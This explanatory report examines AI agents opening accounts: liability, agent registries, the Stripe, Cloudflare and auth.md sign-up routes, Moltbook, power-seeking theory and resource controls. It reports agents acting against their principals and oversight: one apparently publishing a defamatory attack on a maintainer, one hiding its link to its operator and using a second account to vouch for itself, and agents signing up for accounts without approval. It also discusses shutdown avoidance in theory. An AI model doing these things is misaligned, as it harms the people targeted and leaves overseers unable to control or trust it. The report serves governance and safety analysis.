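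The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that the operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of reach. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator seems to have supplied the accounts, though the published statements don't establish who filled in each registration form. There is no sign that the agent signed up against the operator's wishes, so the operator probably approved the sign-ups.

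The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The Decoder reports that the operator described the project as a "social experiment" and apologised to Shambaugh. The operator had told the agent to answer comments without asking first, and the agent's personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down". Shambaugh estimated the odds of each version of events, and these appear below with the legal question each version raises.

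| What happened | Shambaugh's odds | Main question about liability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack by itself | 75% | Was it careless to run the agent with so little supervision? |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | Did the operator knowingly publish something defamatory? |
| A person wrote it and pretended to be an agent | 5% | Did that person defame him? AI is irrelevant. |

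The operator could be liable in any of these versions, but a defamation claim might still fail. Calling someone insecure is usually an opinion, which isn't defamatory under US law. Shambaugh says the attack also contained invented facts, which would give him a stronger case. According to a later comment from the agent's account, the operator didn't tell it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. An instruction given that late would be a poor defence to negligence, which depends on the precautions someone took beforehand.

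Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them. The search succeeded only as far as the operator wanted it to. GitHub may hold relevant records, but a victim would need a court order to get them.

Responsibility could become harder to trace when a task passes through many agents. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection and consults models from other companies. One of these agents connects the house to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

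### Registering agents

After his experience, Shambaugh called for rules that would make operators liable, let people trace agents to their owners, and require platforms to enforce both. Blycha and colleagues propose a detailed way to do this. They argue that today's technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly authorized it.

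In their design, a public registry would link each agent to at least one identified person or company. Each entry would come with legal terms that software could check before the agent acted, and revoking those terms would end the agent's authority. They want governments to require agents to register before taking part in the economy, and organisations to deal only with registered agents. In the florist's case, the cloud company could look up the assistant, see that its spending limit was $100, and refuse to rent it the machines. The rival could find the start-up's name without first suing an unnamed "John Doe" defendant.

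The main weakness of registration is that a service can ask for a registration number only if it knows it is dealing with an agent. MJ Rathbun openly described itself as an AI, but an operator who wanted to avoid responsibility could tell an agent to pose as a person. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the registration system among its limits. Registration would therefore work best at services with good bot detection or identity checks, and would add little at a forum that accepts any email address. Even where registration works, the registered owner could be a company with no assets or someone paid to lend their name.

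Automatic checks would also handle some harms much better than others. Software can compare a $4,000 bill with a $100 limit, but it can't use a legal clause to determine whether the rival really sprays her roses with pesticide. The plan hasn't been tested at scale, and it lists empirical validation among its open questions.

Registration could harm people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee who uses an agent to publish evidence of wrongdoing. It would also give whoever ran the registry the power to shut an agent out of much of the economy. Requiring registration only for agents that spend money or enter contracts would avoid some of these problems, but it wouldn't have identified the person behind MJ Rathbun.

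### Giving agents a company of their own

Arbel and colleagues call the link between an agent's action and a responsible person "thin" identity, which registration could provide. They argue that the law will also need "thick" identity, a way to tell agents apart as lasting actors with consistent goals, so that it can penalise the agent that caused a harm.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin takes the opposite view. He argues that because the law doesn't treat AI as capable of bearing responsibility, the law's task is to divide rights and duties among human beings. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl similarly want responsibility to stay with people and the firms that deploy agents, and argue that technical and commercial systems already limit much of what agents can do wrong. The florist's case mostly supports them. Under existing law, someone can be sued for each loss, and the law's gaps have more to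 do with purely financial harm, missing evidence and anonymous accounts than with the legal status of software.

Arbel and colleagues argue that holding users liable won't prevent the mistakes an agent makes when everyone was careful. A florist who had to check every decision her AI assistant made might as well do the work herself, so she will inevitably miss some mistakes, even if she has to pay for them. They compare this to a Walmart employee who commits murder. If the law could punish only Walmart, the person best placed to prevent the killing would have no legal reason not to commit it. An employee can lose wages or go to prison, but software has nothing to lose unless the law lets it control something of value.

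One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own but AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to identify themselves, and changes of ownership would take effect only once publicly recorded. An AI manager would hold a digital certificate and could give other agents limited permission to use it. The law would treat an action as the company's only if it carried the certificate, so courts wouldn't have to work out which copy of an agent had placed an order.

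The A-corp would also own the money and computing power its agents needed for their goals. Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to guard these resources by sharing control only with agents whose goals match their own. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Those that survived would behave like single actors with consistent goals, and would avoid breaking the law because paying damages would reduce their resources.

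In the florist's case, an A-corp could shift the loss to others without preventing it. Suppose she sets one up with $1,000 and it runs up the same $4,000 cloud bill. The cloud company gets at most $1,000, and the rival wins a judgment against a company with no money to pay it. Arbel and colleagues would allow the owner to be held liable if she could reasonably have prevented the harm, but not if she had been careful. The cloud company can protect itself by asking for a deposit. The rival never chose to deal with the A-corp, so protecting her would require something like compulsory insurance.

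The theory also assumes that agents care about keeping their resources. An agent that manages a business for years may care, but an assistant with a two-week advertising job may have no use for money afterwards. In the AISI incident, the agent kept pressing the maintainers until it had used up its token allowance. Market selection could eventually remove badly run A-corps, but only after they had harmed someone.

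Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, has argued that governments should ban companies run by algorithms because such companies would mostly be useful for crime and could move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could control A-corps through access to American markets and computing power. That might work for a company that needs a large data centre, but the agent that attacked Shambaugh needed only a virtual machine, a few accounts and access to other companies' models.

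## Sign-up on a person's behalf: services that let agents register

Some services avoid many of these disputes by letting agents register openly. In a delegated sign-up, an agent uses a route the service permits to open an account for an identified person who has agreed to it. If a florist asks her AI agent to open an account with a courier, and it fills in the ordinary form under her real name, the sign-up doesn't qualify because the courier thinks she is filling in the form herself. It also doesn't qualify if the agent uses a route the courier offers for agents but doesn't ask her first.

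The resulting account may look the same either way. But as with a shared password, a courier that doesn't know about the agent can't limit or block it without doing the same to its owner.

### The Cloudflare and Stripe protocol, step by step

The protocol that Cloudflare and Stripe launched on 30 April 2026 is part of Stripe Projects, a tool that programmers and their agents run by typing commands. Suppose the florist, who already takes card payments through Stripe, asks a coding agent to build her an online shop.

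1. The florist signs in to Stripe.
2. The agent requests a catalogue of services, with plans and prices in a format that software can read, and picks what the shop needs. According to Cloudflare, she doesn't have to know which companies offer what, or give any input at this stage.
3. The agent asks for a Cloudflare product, such as a web address. Stripe vouches for her identity, and Cloudflare creates an account for her email address unless she already has one.
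4. Cloudflare returns a key. Stripe's tool keeps an encrypted copy and writes a readable one to a settings file in the project, where the agent can use it.
5. If the product costs money, Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token to bill, subject to the default cap of $100 a month per provider.

The account belongs to the florist. According to Mestci's write-up of a talk by Stripe's product lead (*Stripe*, 2026), each provider bills her directly using its own token, and Stripe has no role between them after it completes the setup.

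Providers rely on Stripe's know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Lahtinen (2026) writes in *Your agent can now provision Prisma Postgres through Stripe* that anyone with a Stripe business account has an email address that is "already KYC-verified and tied to a real person". Prisma, a database company, therefore opens an account without a form.

That may be reasonable for an established business, but Stripe is also starting to let other platforms bring in their own users. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* warns that a contact email alone doesn't establish who owns an account. The owner might also have to give a legal name, a date of birth and a code sent by email, and the requirements vary by country and type of account. Providers may therefore rely on Stripe for customers it has checked to different degrees, which is close to the loophole that worried the FCC.

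### What the person still approves

The person has to sign in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms and add a payment method if none is on file, but doesn't have to approve anything else. The agent can ask for approval at other points, but the protocol doesn't require it to do so before creating each new account.

Accepting the terms may not even involve reading them. Stripe offers a setting that accepts providers' terms without prompting, and an example in its command reference adds an analytics plan with this setting on and all prompts off. Tessl's *stripe-projects*, a copy of Stripe's instructions for coding agents, has the agent turn the setting on when it first sets up a project, although the person still has to approve the sign-in in a browser. It isn't clear how this fits with Cloudflare's requirement that a human accept its terms. If the florist asked for the account, she is probably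 bound by the terms anyway.

The spending cap protects her better, but it applies to each provider separately, so the limits add up. In Stripe's example, a $100 limit with three providers allows $300 in total. Stripe now lists more than 60 providers, so the same limit could in principle allow over $6,000 a month. To cap her total spending, she has to divide her budget among the providers herself. She should also check the default limit, which is often $50 according to Kernel, a company that rents out browsers for agents.

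Lahtinen writes that, within a single provider, the cap covers both the plan and any charges for extra use, and that an upgrade fails if it would cost more than the cap. But free accounts don't count towards the cap, so it doesn't limit how many accounts an agent can open.

Undoing a sign-up can take longer than making one. A provider account stays linked to the florist's Stripe account until she unlinks it. At Prisma, removing a database cancels its credentials immediately but leaves any paid plan running, so she has to downgrade the plan and unlink Prisma separately. Removing a service also leaves old credentials in her project's files.

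### How it has grown

In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna announced 16 new providers, bringing the catalogue to 49. The current list includes AgentMail for inboxes, AgentPhone and Twilio for communications, and GitLab. An agent can therefore register with GitLab through Stripe, while GitHub, a GitLab competitor, still bans automated registration.

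The number of providers shows that companies want agents as customers, but not how many accounts agents have opened. Banna, who leads the product at Stripe, says agents make 70% of the requests for programming resources that come through Stripe's command-line tool, an indirect sign of demand. Investors expect demand to grow. PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026) reports that four start-ups together raised that sum this year to build communication, search and data services for agents.

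Cloudflare now lets any platform whose users sign in vouch for them, which previously only Stripe could do. A company that makes a coding agent, for example, can ask Cloudflare to open an account for one of its users and receive a key to act for that user. Stripe is testing a similar service with selected platforms, which could then open accounts at many providers. When Mestci described the talk in August, Stripe had not yet published the protocol's specification, but it planned to and hoped the protocol would become a shared standard.

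### Other ways to register an agent

*Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026), from the login-software company WorkOS, proposes a competing design that doesn't need a central catalogue. Each service would publish a text file explaining how agents can register, and could accept either or both of two kinds of proof.

With the first, the company that runs the agent signs a statement, addressed to a particular service, that the agent is acting for a particular user. The format comes from a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Unlike a signed web request, the statement names the user as well as the company behind the agent. If the user later withdraws permission in the agent company's settings, the company notifies the service using an existing OpenID standard for logging people out.

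The service still has to trust that the agent company got the user's consent. WorkOS expects the company to do so before signing, but the service receives only the signature. A careless company could therefore vouch for sign-ups its users never wanted.

Alternatively, the user receives a six-digit code from the service and gives it to the agent. The service can withhold the credential until then, or issue a limited one immediately and widen its permissions afterwards. AgentMail's inboxes work much like the second version.

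WorkOS built auth.md into its own product in August, according to its *Agent Registration* (2026). Adoption elsewhere may take longer. Cloudflare worked with WorkOS on the launch, but writes in its own *auth.md* file for agents that it doesn't yet offer this kind of registration.

*Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, by Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, describes accounts that an agent can open without signing up. The agent can put a website online immediately and gets a link to pass to its user. Cloudflare deletes the account if nobody uses the link to claim it within 60 minutes.

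An agent doesn't need to know about this option in advance, because Cloudflare's software displays a message explaining how to get a temporary account when the agent tries to publish a site while logged out. A user who asked only for a website may therefore end up with an account she hadn't thought about, though it will be gone within an hour if she does nothing.

Some services can work without accounts. In 2025, Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced x402, a protocol for paying per request. A service replies to a request with a price, and the agent resends the request with a payment attached, usually in a stablecoin. This suits a single search or data file, but not a website that has to stay online or an inbox that has to keep receiving mail.

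The table compares who vouches for the user in each design, what limits the agent, and who can end the arrangement.

| Route | Who vouches | What is capped | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe Projects | Stripe | Monthly spending at each provider | The user, by unlinking the provider |
| auth.md with a signed statement | The company that runs the agent | Permissions, as the service decides | The user, through that company |
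| One-time code (auth.md, AgentMail) | The user, by passing on the code | What the agent can do before the code arrives | The service, or the user once she controls the account |
| Temporary Cloudflare account | Nobody, until a person claims it | Lifetime, at 60 minutes | Cloudflare deletes it unless someone claims it |
| Payment per request | Nobody | The money in the agent's wallet | Whoever funds the wallet |

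Inboxes and phone numbers need more care than the other products in these catalogues because ordinary sign-up forms ask for them. Stripe may know who ordered a number for an agent, but a forum that later sends a code to that number does not get that information. An agent can therefore use a permitted sign-up at one company to help it register at another that never agreed to accept agents.

### Moltbook and open registration

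Registering takes almost no effort on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in late January 2026. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how agents joined. A person sent their agent a link to a file of instructions. The agent followed them to register through Moltbook's API, then sent its owner a link for claiming it. The owner posted a tweet to prove ownership.

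The tweet tied an agent to someone who controlled a Twitter account, so Moltbook relied on whatever checks Twitter had made. A later version of the instructions, in a copy that a user uploaded to LM Studio, adds an email check before the tweet.

When the security company Wiz examined Moltbook on 31 January, anyone who looked in the right place could read and change the site's whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but its database listed only about 17,000 human owners, about one for every 88 agents. The site didn't limit how fast someone could register agents. Neowin reports that Wiz researcher Gal Nagli created more than 400,000 accounts.

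The ratio does not show how many agents a typical owner ran. If Nagli's accounts are in the total, one person produced over a quarter of it. Because agents registered before anyone claimed them, the total may also include many that never had an owner. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 27,269 agents behind all the posts and comments it studied over nine days, less than 2% of the advertised figure. Dividing that number by Wiz's count of owners gives fewer than two active agents per owner. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different periods, but it suggests that most registered agents did little or nothing.

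The active accounts may not all have been run by AI. Moltbook had no way to check, and a person could post as an agent by sending a simple request. The exposed database also contained the keys to every agent's account. Until Moltbook fixed the flaw with Wiz's help, anyone who found the keys could have posted as any agent, so an account's verified owner was weak evidence of who had written its posts.

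Moltbook could have prevented most of the inflation in its membership count by limiting registrations per owner, or by deleting unclaimed accounts as Cloudflare does. Neither measure would have shown whether a post came from software. That hardly matters to a hosting company as long as someone pays the bill, but it mattered to Moltbook because its whole appeal was that its members were agents.

The instruction file required each agent to check Moltbook about every four hours, download a fresh set of instructions and follow them. An owner who approved the sign-up without reading the file had also agreed to let the site keep directing the agent.

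### Whether permitted routes solve the problem

A permitted sign-up route helps an agent that is trying to behave well, because the agent can openly identify the user it is acting for. Without such a route, an agent that reaches a form meant for people has to stop, ask the user to take over or pass itself off as the user. Permitted routes also give users a better chance of finding accounts they didn't want. Stripe Projects, for example, can list the providers linked to a project and what each has charged.

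Like a public registry of agents, permitted sign-up routes do little about an agent that tries to hide its connection to its operator, as the one in the AISI incident did. They might help indirectly, because a service that offers one has a better reason to block software from its ordinary sign-up form, though it can do so only if its bot detection is good enough.

The same routes also make unwanted accounts easier to open. Filling in an ordinary sign-up form is tedious, but it gives a person time to wonder whether they need the account. Stripe instructs agents not to send users to sign up manually, and to check the catalogue even when someone only asks how to get a key for a service. It also tells them to suggest three to five more services from other categories after adding one. The user still has to accept these suggestions, but a busy user may accept them all without reading what they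 are.

Some commands open accounts with several companies at once. Stripe offers app templates, and one for a subscription business lists eight providers. Three of them host websites, so an app may not need all eight, but a single command sets up the accounts it does need. A programmer can also share a list of services as a link, and anyone who starts a project from that link gets the same set. Someone who wants a working app may therefore end up with accounts at companies they never considered.

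One of Stripe's sample requests for agents is "Set up the services this repo needs and explain what changed." The user gives a general approval and learns only afterwards which accounts the agent opened. This is risky if one of the services will store her customers' addresses, even if all the accounts are free, because she can't judge from a low price how well a company protects that data.

An agent can also misunderstand a request that the user did make. InfoQ (2026) cites an example from the developer Patrick Hughes in which an agent buys the web address acme-corp.io for someone who meant acme.io. The agent has permission to buy an address, uses an approved route and probably stays within its budget.

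A permitted route could weaken the user's position in a dispute. If an agent registers the florist through a courier's web form without asking, she can say that someone else typed her name. If it registers her through Stripe, the provider can point to her login, the payment method she added and the limit she set. These are good evidence that she let the agent open accounts in general, though they don't show that she wanted this one.

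Stripe's rules for platforms address this much better than its command-line tool does. A platform must get fresh approval before it connects a user to a provider, creates a resource or raises a spending limit. Before a paid or destructive action, it must show and record the provider, the service, the price and terms, and the usage limit. If any of these change before it acts, it must ask again. Stripe also tells platforms to treat providers' descriptions as untrusted, since a provider could write text that steers an agent towards its product or gets it to skip the approval step.

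These records, which include who approved each action and when, would also help researchers measure unapproved sign-ups. But people who see too many approval requests tend to click "yes". For a project that needs several services, it would probably work better to show the user one list, with the price of each service, the data it will hold and a total budget, and ask again only if the agent tries to add a service that isn't listed.

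## Whether opening an account is acquiring a resource

An agent acquires a resource when it gains money, computing power, access or standing that lets it do more later. Researchers who study how people might lose control of AI treat this as a warning sign, and AISI made obtaining resources one of RepliBench's four domains. If opening an account counts, developers have reason to test for it and operators to track it, even when the accounts are free.

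The argument for counting accounts goes as follows:

1. A resource is whatever widens what an agent can do later.
2. An account does this through credentials, quotas, reach, reputation and persistence.
3. Rules and tests that track resource acquisition should therefore count accounts.

A credential lets the agent use the service again. A quota supplies something useful, such as the $300 of computing credit in a Google Cloud trial. Reach means an audience, like the 98 newsletter subscribers that one AI Village agent gained in a week. Reputation makes strangers more willing to trust the agent, which is why the agent in the AISI incident used a second GitHub account to vouch for its code. Persistence means the account still exists after the agent stops running, so later agents can use it, as some did in the same incident.

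### Why more resources help with most goals

The idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps is older than language models. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A sufficiently powerful robot would resist being turned off, because it could no longer play. It would also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, including chess. Omohundro warns that nothing in such a goal would make the robot care whom it hurt to get these resources.

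In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general version, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Arbel and colleagues apply this to AI agents in their "resource constraint thesis". They argue that whatever its goal, an AI agent needs money, energy and especially computing power, without which it can't run.

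Accounts don't appear on these lists. But an agent on the internet can't acquire energy or matter directly. It usually rents computing power and receives money as payment, and doing either normally requires an account.

The simplest part of the theory fits in one line of mathematics. Let A be the set of plans open to an agent, and let u(a) measure how well plan a serves the agent's goal. The best the agent can do is the highest value of u(a) in the set, written V(A). If a new account makes one more plan, b, possible, then

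V(A ∪ {b}) = max(V(A), u(b)) ≥ V(A)

A new plan never lowers the best value the agent can attain, because the agent can ignore it. It raises that value only if it is better than every old plan. A courier account helps an agent that has to deliver flowers, but not one that has to write a wedding speech.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extends this from one goal to many. It defines an agent's power in a situation as roughly the best value the agent could attain from there, averaged over a range of possible goals. Suppose that, under a randomly chosen goal, each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1. An agent stuck with one outcome gets 1/2 on average, and an agent that can choose between two gets 2/3. With n outcomes, the average is n/(n + 1). The second outcome adds about 0.17 to the average, while the tenth adds less than 0.01.

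On this measure, an agent's first hosting account matters much more than its tenth if each account would do the same job. The tenth adds more if the accounts' resources can be combined. Ten trials with $300 of credit each provide $3,000 of computing, enough for plans that no single trial could support.

Turner and colleagues then prove that, in certain environments, keeping options open is best for most goals. Suppose the right-hand path at a fork leads to a copy of everything on the left, plus something extra. For any goal that makes going left best, swapping the values of the outcomes on the left with those of their copies on the right gives a goal that makes going right best. So going right is best for at least as many goals as going left.

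A similar argument applies to shutdown. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state permanently, so if it is meant to maximise its long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is the better strategy for most possible goals. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is the better strategy for most goals, including those unrelated to the usual score.

These results apply to agents that always choose the best plan. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing a setting, such as the agent's goal, can redirect the agent towards different outcomes.

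### What the mathematics leaves out

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that give a lot of weight to the future will accumulate resources. They also state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

One of their lesser-known results suggests that many sign-ups add very little to an agent's power. The result covers any two situations that an agent can move between in a single step, in either direction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's power in the two differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one. With γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

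If an agent can open and close an account whenever it wants, it gains almost nothing by already having one. An account matters more if the agent might not be able to get it later, for example because the service normally requires a phone code or a person's help. Checks that make accounts hard to open therefore make an account more of a resource to an agent that already has one.

The inequality leaves out the effort of making the new plan available. Suppose one task in 20 needs a phone number, and having one ready saves an agent ten minutes on such a task. The number then saves half a minute per task on average. If it takes five minutes to get, the agent recovers that time after about ten tasks, so an agent that does one job and stops has little reason to get a number just in case. The incentive is stronger for an agent that works for months and remembers what it has.

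Although an agent can ignore a plan it doesn't want, other people may still react to its account. A florist who finds eight accounts she never asked for may stop using her assistant, which would leave it able to do less than before. A service may ban the agent, or a thief may try to steal its keys. The theory can represent these reactions only as fixed features of the environment. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from others.

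**Whether real models behave this way.** "Most goals" refers to a count of all possible goals, but developers try to train good goals into a model rather than choosing goals at random. Trained models also rarely choose the best possible plan. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also cite critics, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who think people who fear power-seeking machines are projecting human instincts onto them.

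Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, questions the thesis even for agents with randomly selected desires. He uses decision theory to show that such agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their own desires and give them more choices later. But he argues that we shouldn't think them more likely than not to acquire resources. One reply is that his models contain no action like getting money now to pursue a goal later, so they can't show whether agents would do this. The disagreement matters less for accounts than it seems, because the case for counting an account as a resource rests mainly on the further choices it gives the agent, and Gallow accepts that agents would lean towards having more choices.

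The incidents so far support only part of the theory. In the AISI and PyPI cases, agents opened accounts because their plans required them. These cases show that an account can be a useful step towards a goal that doesn't mention accounts, but not that models collect accounts for possible future use. The agent that left accounts and instructions for other agents came closest to doing that, but it left them for agents working on the same challenge.

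### Bookmarks, downloads and trivial accounts

The first step of the argument defines a resource as anything that widens what an agent can do later. That definition is so broad that it includes bookmarks, saved web pages, downloaded manuals and the agent's notes to itself, which few people want to regulate.

Zhu and Wang (2026) use a narrower scope in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*. Their system for controlling what agents acquire excludes ordinary tool installation unless it creates an account, a credential, a resource at an outside provider or a new identity that can act for itself. This distinction makes practical sense because wiping the agent's computer deletes a saved bookmark but not an account at another company.

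The line works better as a rule about which acquisitions need a record outside the agent's own computer than as a general definition of a resource. It isn't a good definition because it includes a newsletter subscription but leaves out a downloaded program for breaking into networks, which could expand an agent's abilities far more.

It also matters who gains the resource. If an agent opens a hosting account in the florist's name, gives her the password and keeps no key, she has gained a resource and the agent has gained almost nothing. If the agent keeps the password in a file she never opens, it can use the account even if she forgets the account exists. The argument is therefore mainly about agent-held accounts, whose credentials an agent controls in practice.

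A critic could accept all this and still object that most accounts are trivial, easy to close and necessary for the task. The objection is right about most accounts, but each part of it has exceptions:

- An inbox seems trivial, but its value depends on what it leads to, such as a developer account and a rented computer.
- An account is easy to close only if someone knows about it. The florist can't close an account that sends all its messages to an inbox only her assistant reads.
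- A task may explain why an agent opened an account, but not why it still has the account a month after the task ended.

The argument shows that some accounts are resources, but not that every rule about resources should treat all accounts alike. If agents had to report every account they opened, most of the reports would be about minor ones, such as newsletter sign-ups.

### What OpenAI's rules cover

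OpenAI's published rules deal with accounts only indirectly. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, introduced "Research Categories", areas that could pose a risk of severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. Two of these are related to sign-up. "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" would include an AI getting computers to run copies of itself, and "Long-range Autonomy" would include tasks long enough for spare accounts to be useful. OpenAI said it was still developing threat models and tests for both.

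OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deliberately sets a high threshold for severity and leaves lesser harms to the company's other safety measures, so a free trial that nobody wanted would probably never fall under it. That threshold is reasonable for a document about catastrophes, but it means the framework can't also guide everyday sign-ups.

OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version of the framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This threshold covers a model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An agent that opened accounts as part of such an attack would be behaving in a way that worries OpenAI, but the threshold does not depend on whether a model opens accounts.

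*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the threshold, so the rules may soon change. It also reported that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. Logging new accounts would presumably cost far less, since agents open accounts much less often than they take other actions.

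OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a more useful test. It defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes evading a developer's or user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Under this definition, whether an account counts depends on how the agent uses it. If the florist forbids her assistant to register anywhere and it registers anyway, it has arguably evaded a user's controls. If it rents a computer she doesn't know about and runs a copy of itself there, she can no longer reliably shut it down. If it opens an unwanted trial account that she can close in a minute, it has done neither, although it acted without her approval. The list of crimes doesn't include fraud, so an account under a false name would count only if it helped the agent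 evade control or commit one of the listed crimes.

### Permission to acquire and permission to use

Zhu and Wang start from a gap in how software usually authorises agents. Most systems check whether an agent may place an order. They don't check whether the agent may use what arrives, which can be quite different from what it ordered. Three cases show the problem:

- **A machine with too much power.** A task allows an agent to spend 20 dollars on one isolated computer that can only read data. The price, payment, order and delivery are all correct, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential and can affect outside networks.
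- **Four free workers.** A task allows one active helper. The agent enrols four under different aliases. They cost nothing, so a spending limit doesn't stop it.
- **A refund.** An agent buys a credential and then gets its money back, but the credential still works. The budget is full again, so the agent can buy a second one, even though the task allows only one.

Cloud companies already draw part of this distinction. Amazon Web Services has one permission for starting a machine and another for attaching a role, which determines what the machine may do. Google Cloud has a similar rule for attaching a service account. Zhu and Wang want one system that works across providers and also covers free accounts and new agents.

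In this design, the agent proposes an acquisition, and software called a broker sets aside the money and places the order. Whatever the provider returns goes into a vault that the agent can't open. The broker then checks with the provider what the new resource can actually do. It activates the resource only if that resource and everything already active together fit within the task's limits. Instead of the password or key, the agent gets a reference that it can use only through the broker, which checks the rules again at each use.

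An operator who considers everything an agent holds together can set rules that a budget can't express, such as letting the agent have the ability to read sensitive data or to publish to the internet, but never both at once. A new grant doesn't reset the count, so an agent limited to one helper couldn't use it to get a second. A refund restores the money, but the old credential still counts toward the limit until someone destroys or permanently blocks it.

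Zhu and Wang prove that their rules hold under stated assumptions. They also tested an implementation on 60 invented cases involving paid services, usage quotas, computers, credentials and new agents. The implementation accepted all 20 safe cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A separately written checker gave the same result in every case and detected all 89 attempts to tamper with the records.

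For comparison, Zhu and Wang ran six simpler checks that used only information such as the price or the original request. Each accepted all 60 cases, including the 40 unsafe ones. This result was guaranteed, because the pair had built the cases to pass those checks. It shows the gap clearly, but it doesn't measure how often real payment or login systems miss a dangerous resource.

Another test used the parts of OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini command-line tools that send requests to other software. The researchers fed 18 of these requests into their system, which controlled containers (isolated environments for running programs) on a local computer. The two safe requests ran to completion, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started anything without authorisation. No AI model chose any of the actions, and none of the experiments opened an online account, made a payment or rented a cloud machine.

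Checking a complete case took about two thousandths of a second on a recent Apple computer, not counting delays from networks, storage or providers. In practice, any slowness would more likely come from waiting for a person to decide something.

The proofs depend on eleven assumptions, some of which are hard to meet outside a laboratory. Every acquisition and every later use has to pass through the broker. Providers have to reliably report what they delivered. The broker must be able to tell when several aliases belong to the same controller and find out what happened to an order after a connection fails.

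Ordinary web sign-up fails the first of these. An agent filling in a registration form often chooses the password, so it has the credential before the account exists. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their vault doesn't work if a provider can deliver a credential directly to a channel the agent controls. They also exclude agents with direct network access or a general command line. Stripe Projects would need changes too, since it leaves a readable key where the agent can use it.

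Providers would also have to publish more. Zhu and Wang looked for 39 pieces of information in each of 32 extracts from public documents on agent payments, communication and replication. The information was missing in 1,230 of the 1,248 cases, and no extract had everything the system needed.

The distinction still improves the argument about accounts. An account the agent can't yet use adds little to what it can do, so a rule about resources could count an account once the agent gains control of it. A florist could let her assistant register for several hosting services while her own software holds the keys until she picks one.

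But the sign-ups could do harm even if the broker held back the keys. By the time the broker checks its vault, the assistant may have accepted a contract in her name and given her address to a company she has never heard of. So even with controls on how an agent uses an account, someone still has to ask whether it should open one.

### Grading accounts

Counting every new account as an acquired resource could overwhelm the people who review them. Suppose a start-up has 1,000 customers whose agents each open five accounts a week. At two minutes per account, checking all 5,000 would take about 167 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. If one account in 100 deserved attention, the reviewers would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. Asking customers to approve each account instead would add to the requests that people already tend to accept without reading.

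This is a good objection to having a person review every account, but not to keeping a record of every account, which software can do. The operator then needs a way to decide which accounts to raise with the user. One simple method is to score each account from 0 to 2 on four questions:

- **What does it add?** Nothing much scores 0, and limited access to one service scores 1. Money, computing power or a way past other services' checks scores 2.
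- **Does it outlast the task?** It scores 0 if the agent's access ends with the task, 1 if it ends later by itself, and 2 if it lasts until someone acts.
- **Can other agents use it?** It scores 0 if they can't, 1 if they can with difficulty, and 2 if anyone with the key or password can.
- **Who can close it?** It scores 0 if the user can easily do so, 1 if she can but some of its effects would remain, and 2 if she can't or probably doesn't know about it.

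The table applies this to five accounts a florist's assistant might open. The newsletter goes to her own inbox. The trial key is for a translation service, lasts two weeks and needs no card. The assistant opens a second developer account with a map company after using up the free quota on the first, and registers it with an inbox only the assistant reads. It rents the phone number for a month through her existing phone account, and it opens the cloud account in her name with her card. The scores are illustrative, and no published standard sets them.

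| Account | What it adds | Outlasts the task | Usable by other agents | Who can close it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Trial key | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Second developer account | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Phone number | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Cloud account with a card | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

An operator might record accounts that score 2 or less, list those that score 3 to 5 when the task ends, and have the agent ask before opening an account that scores 6 or more. If a tenth of the start-up's 5,000 weekly accounts fell into the top group, each customer would get roughly one question every two weeks, which seems few enough that people would read them.

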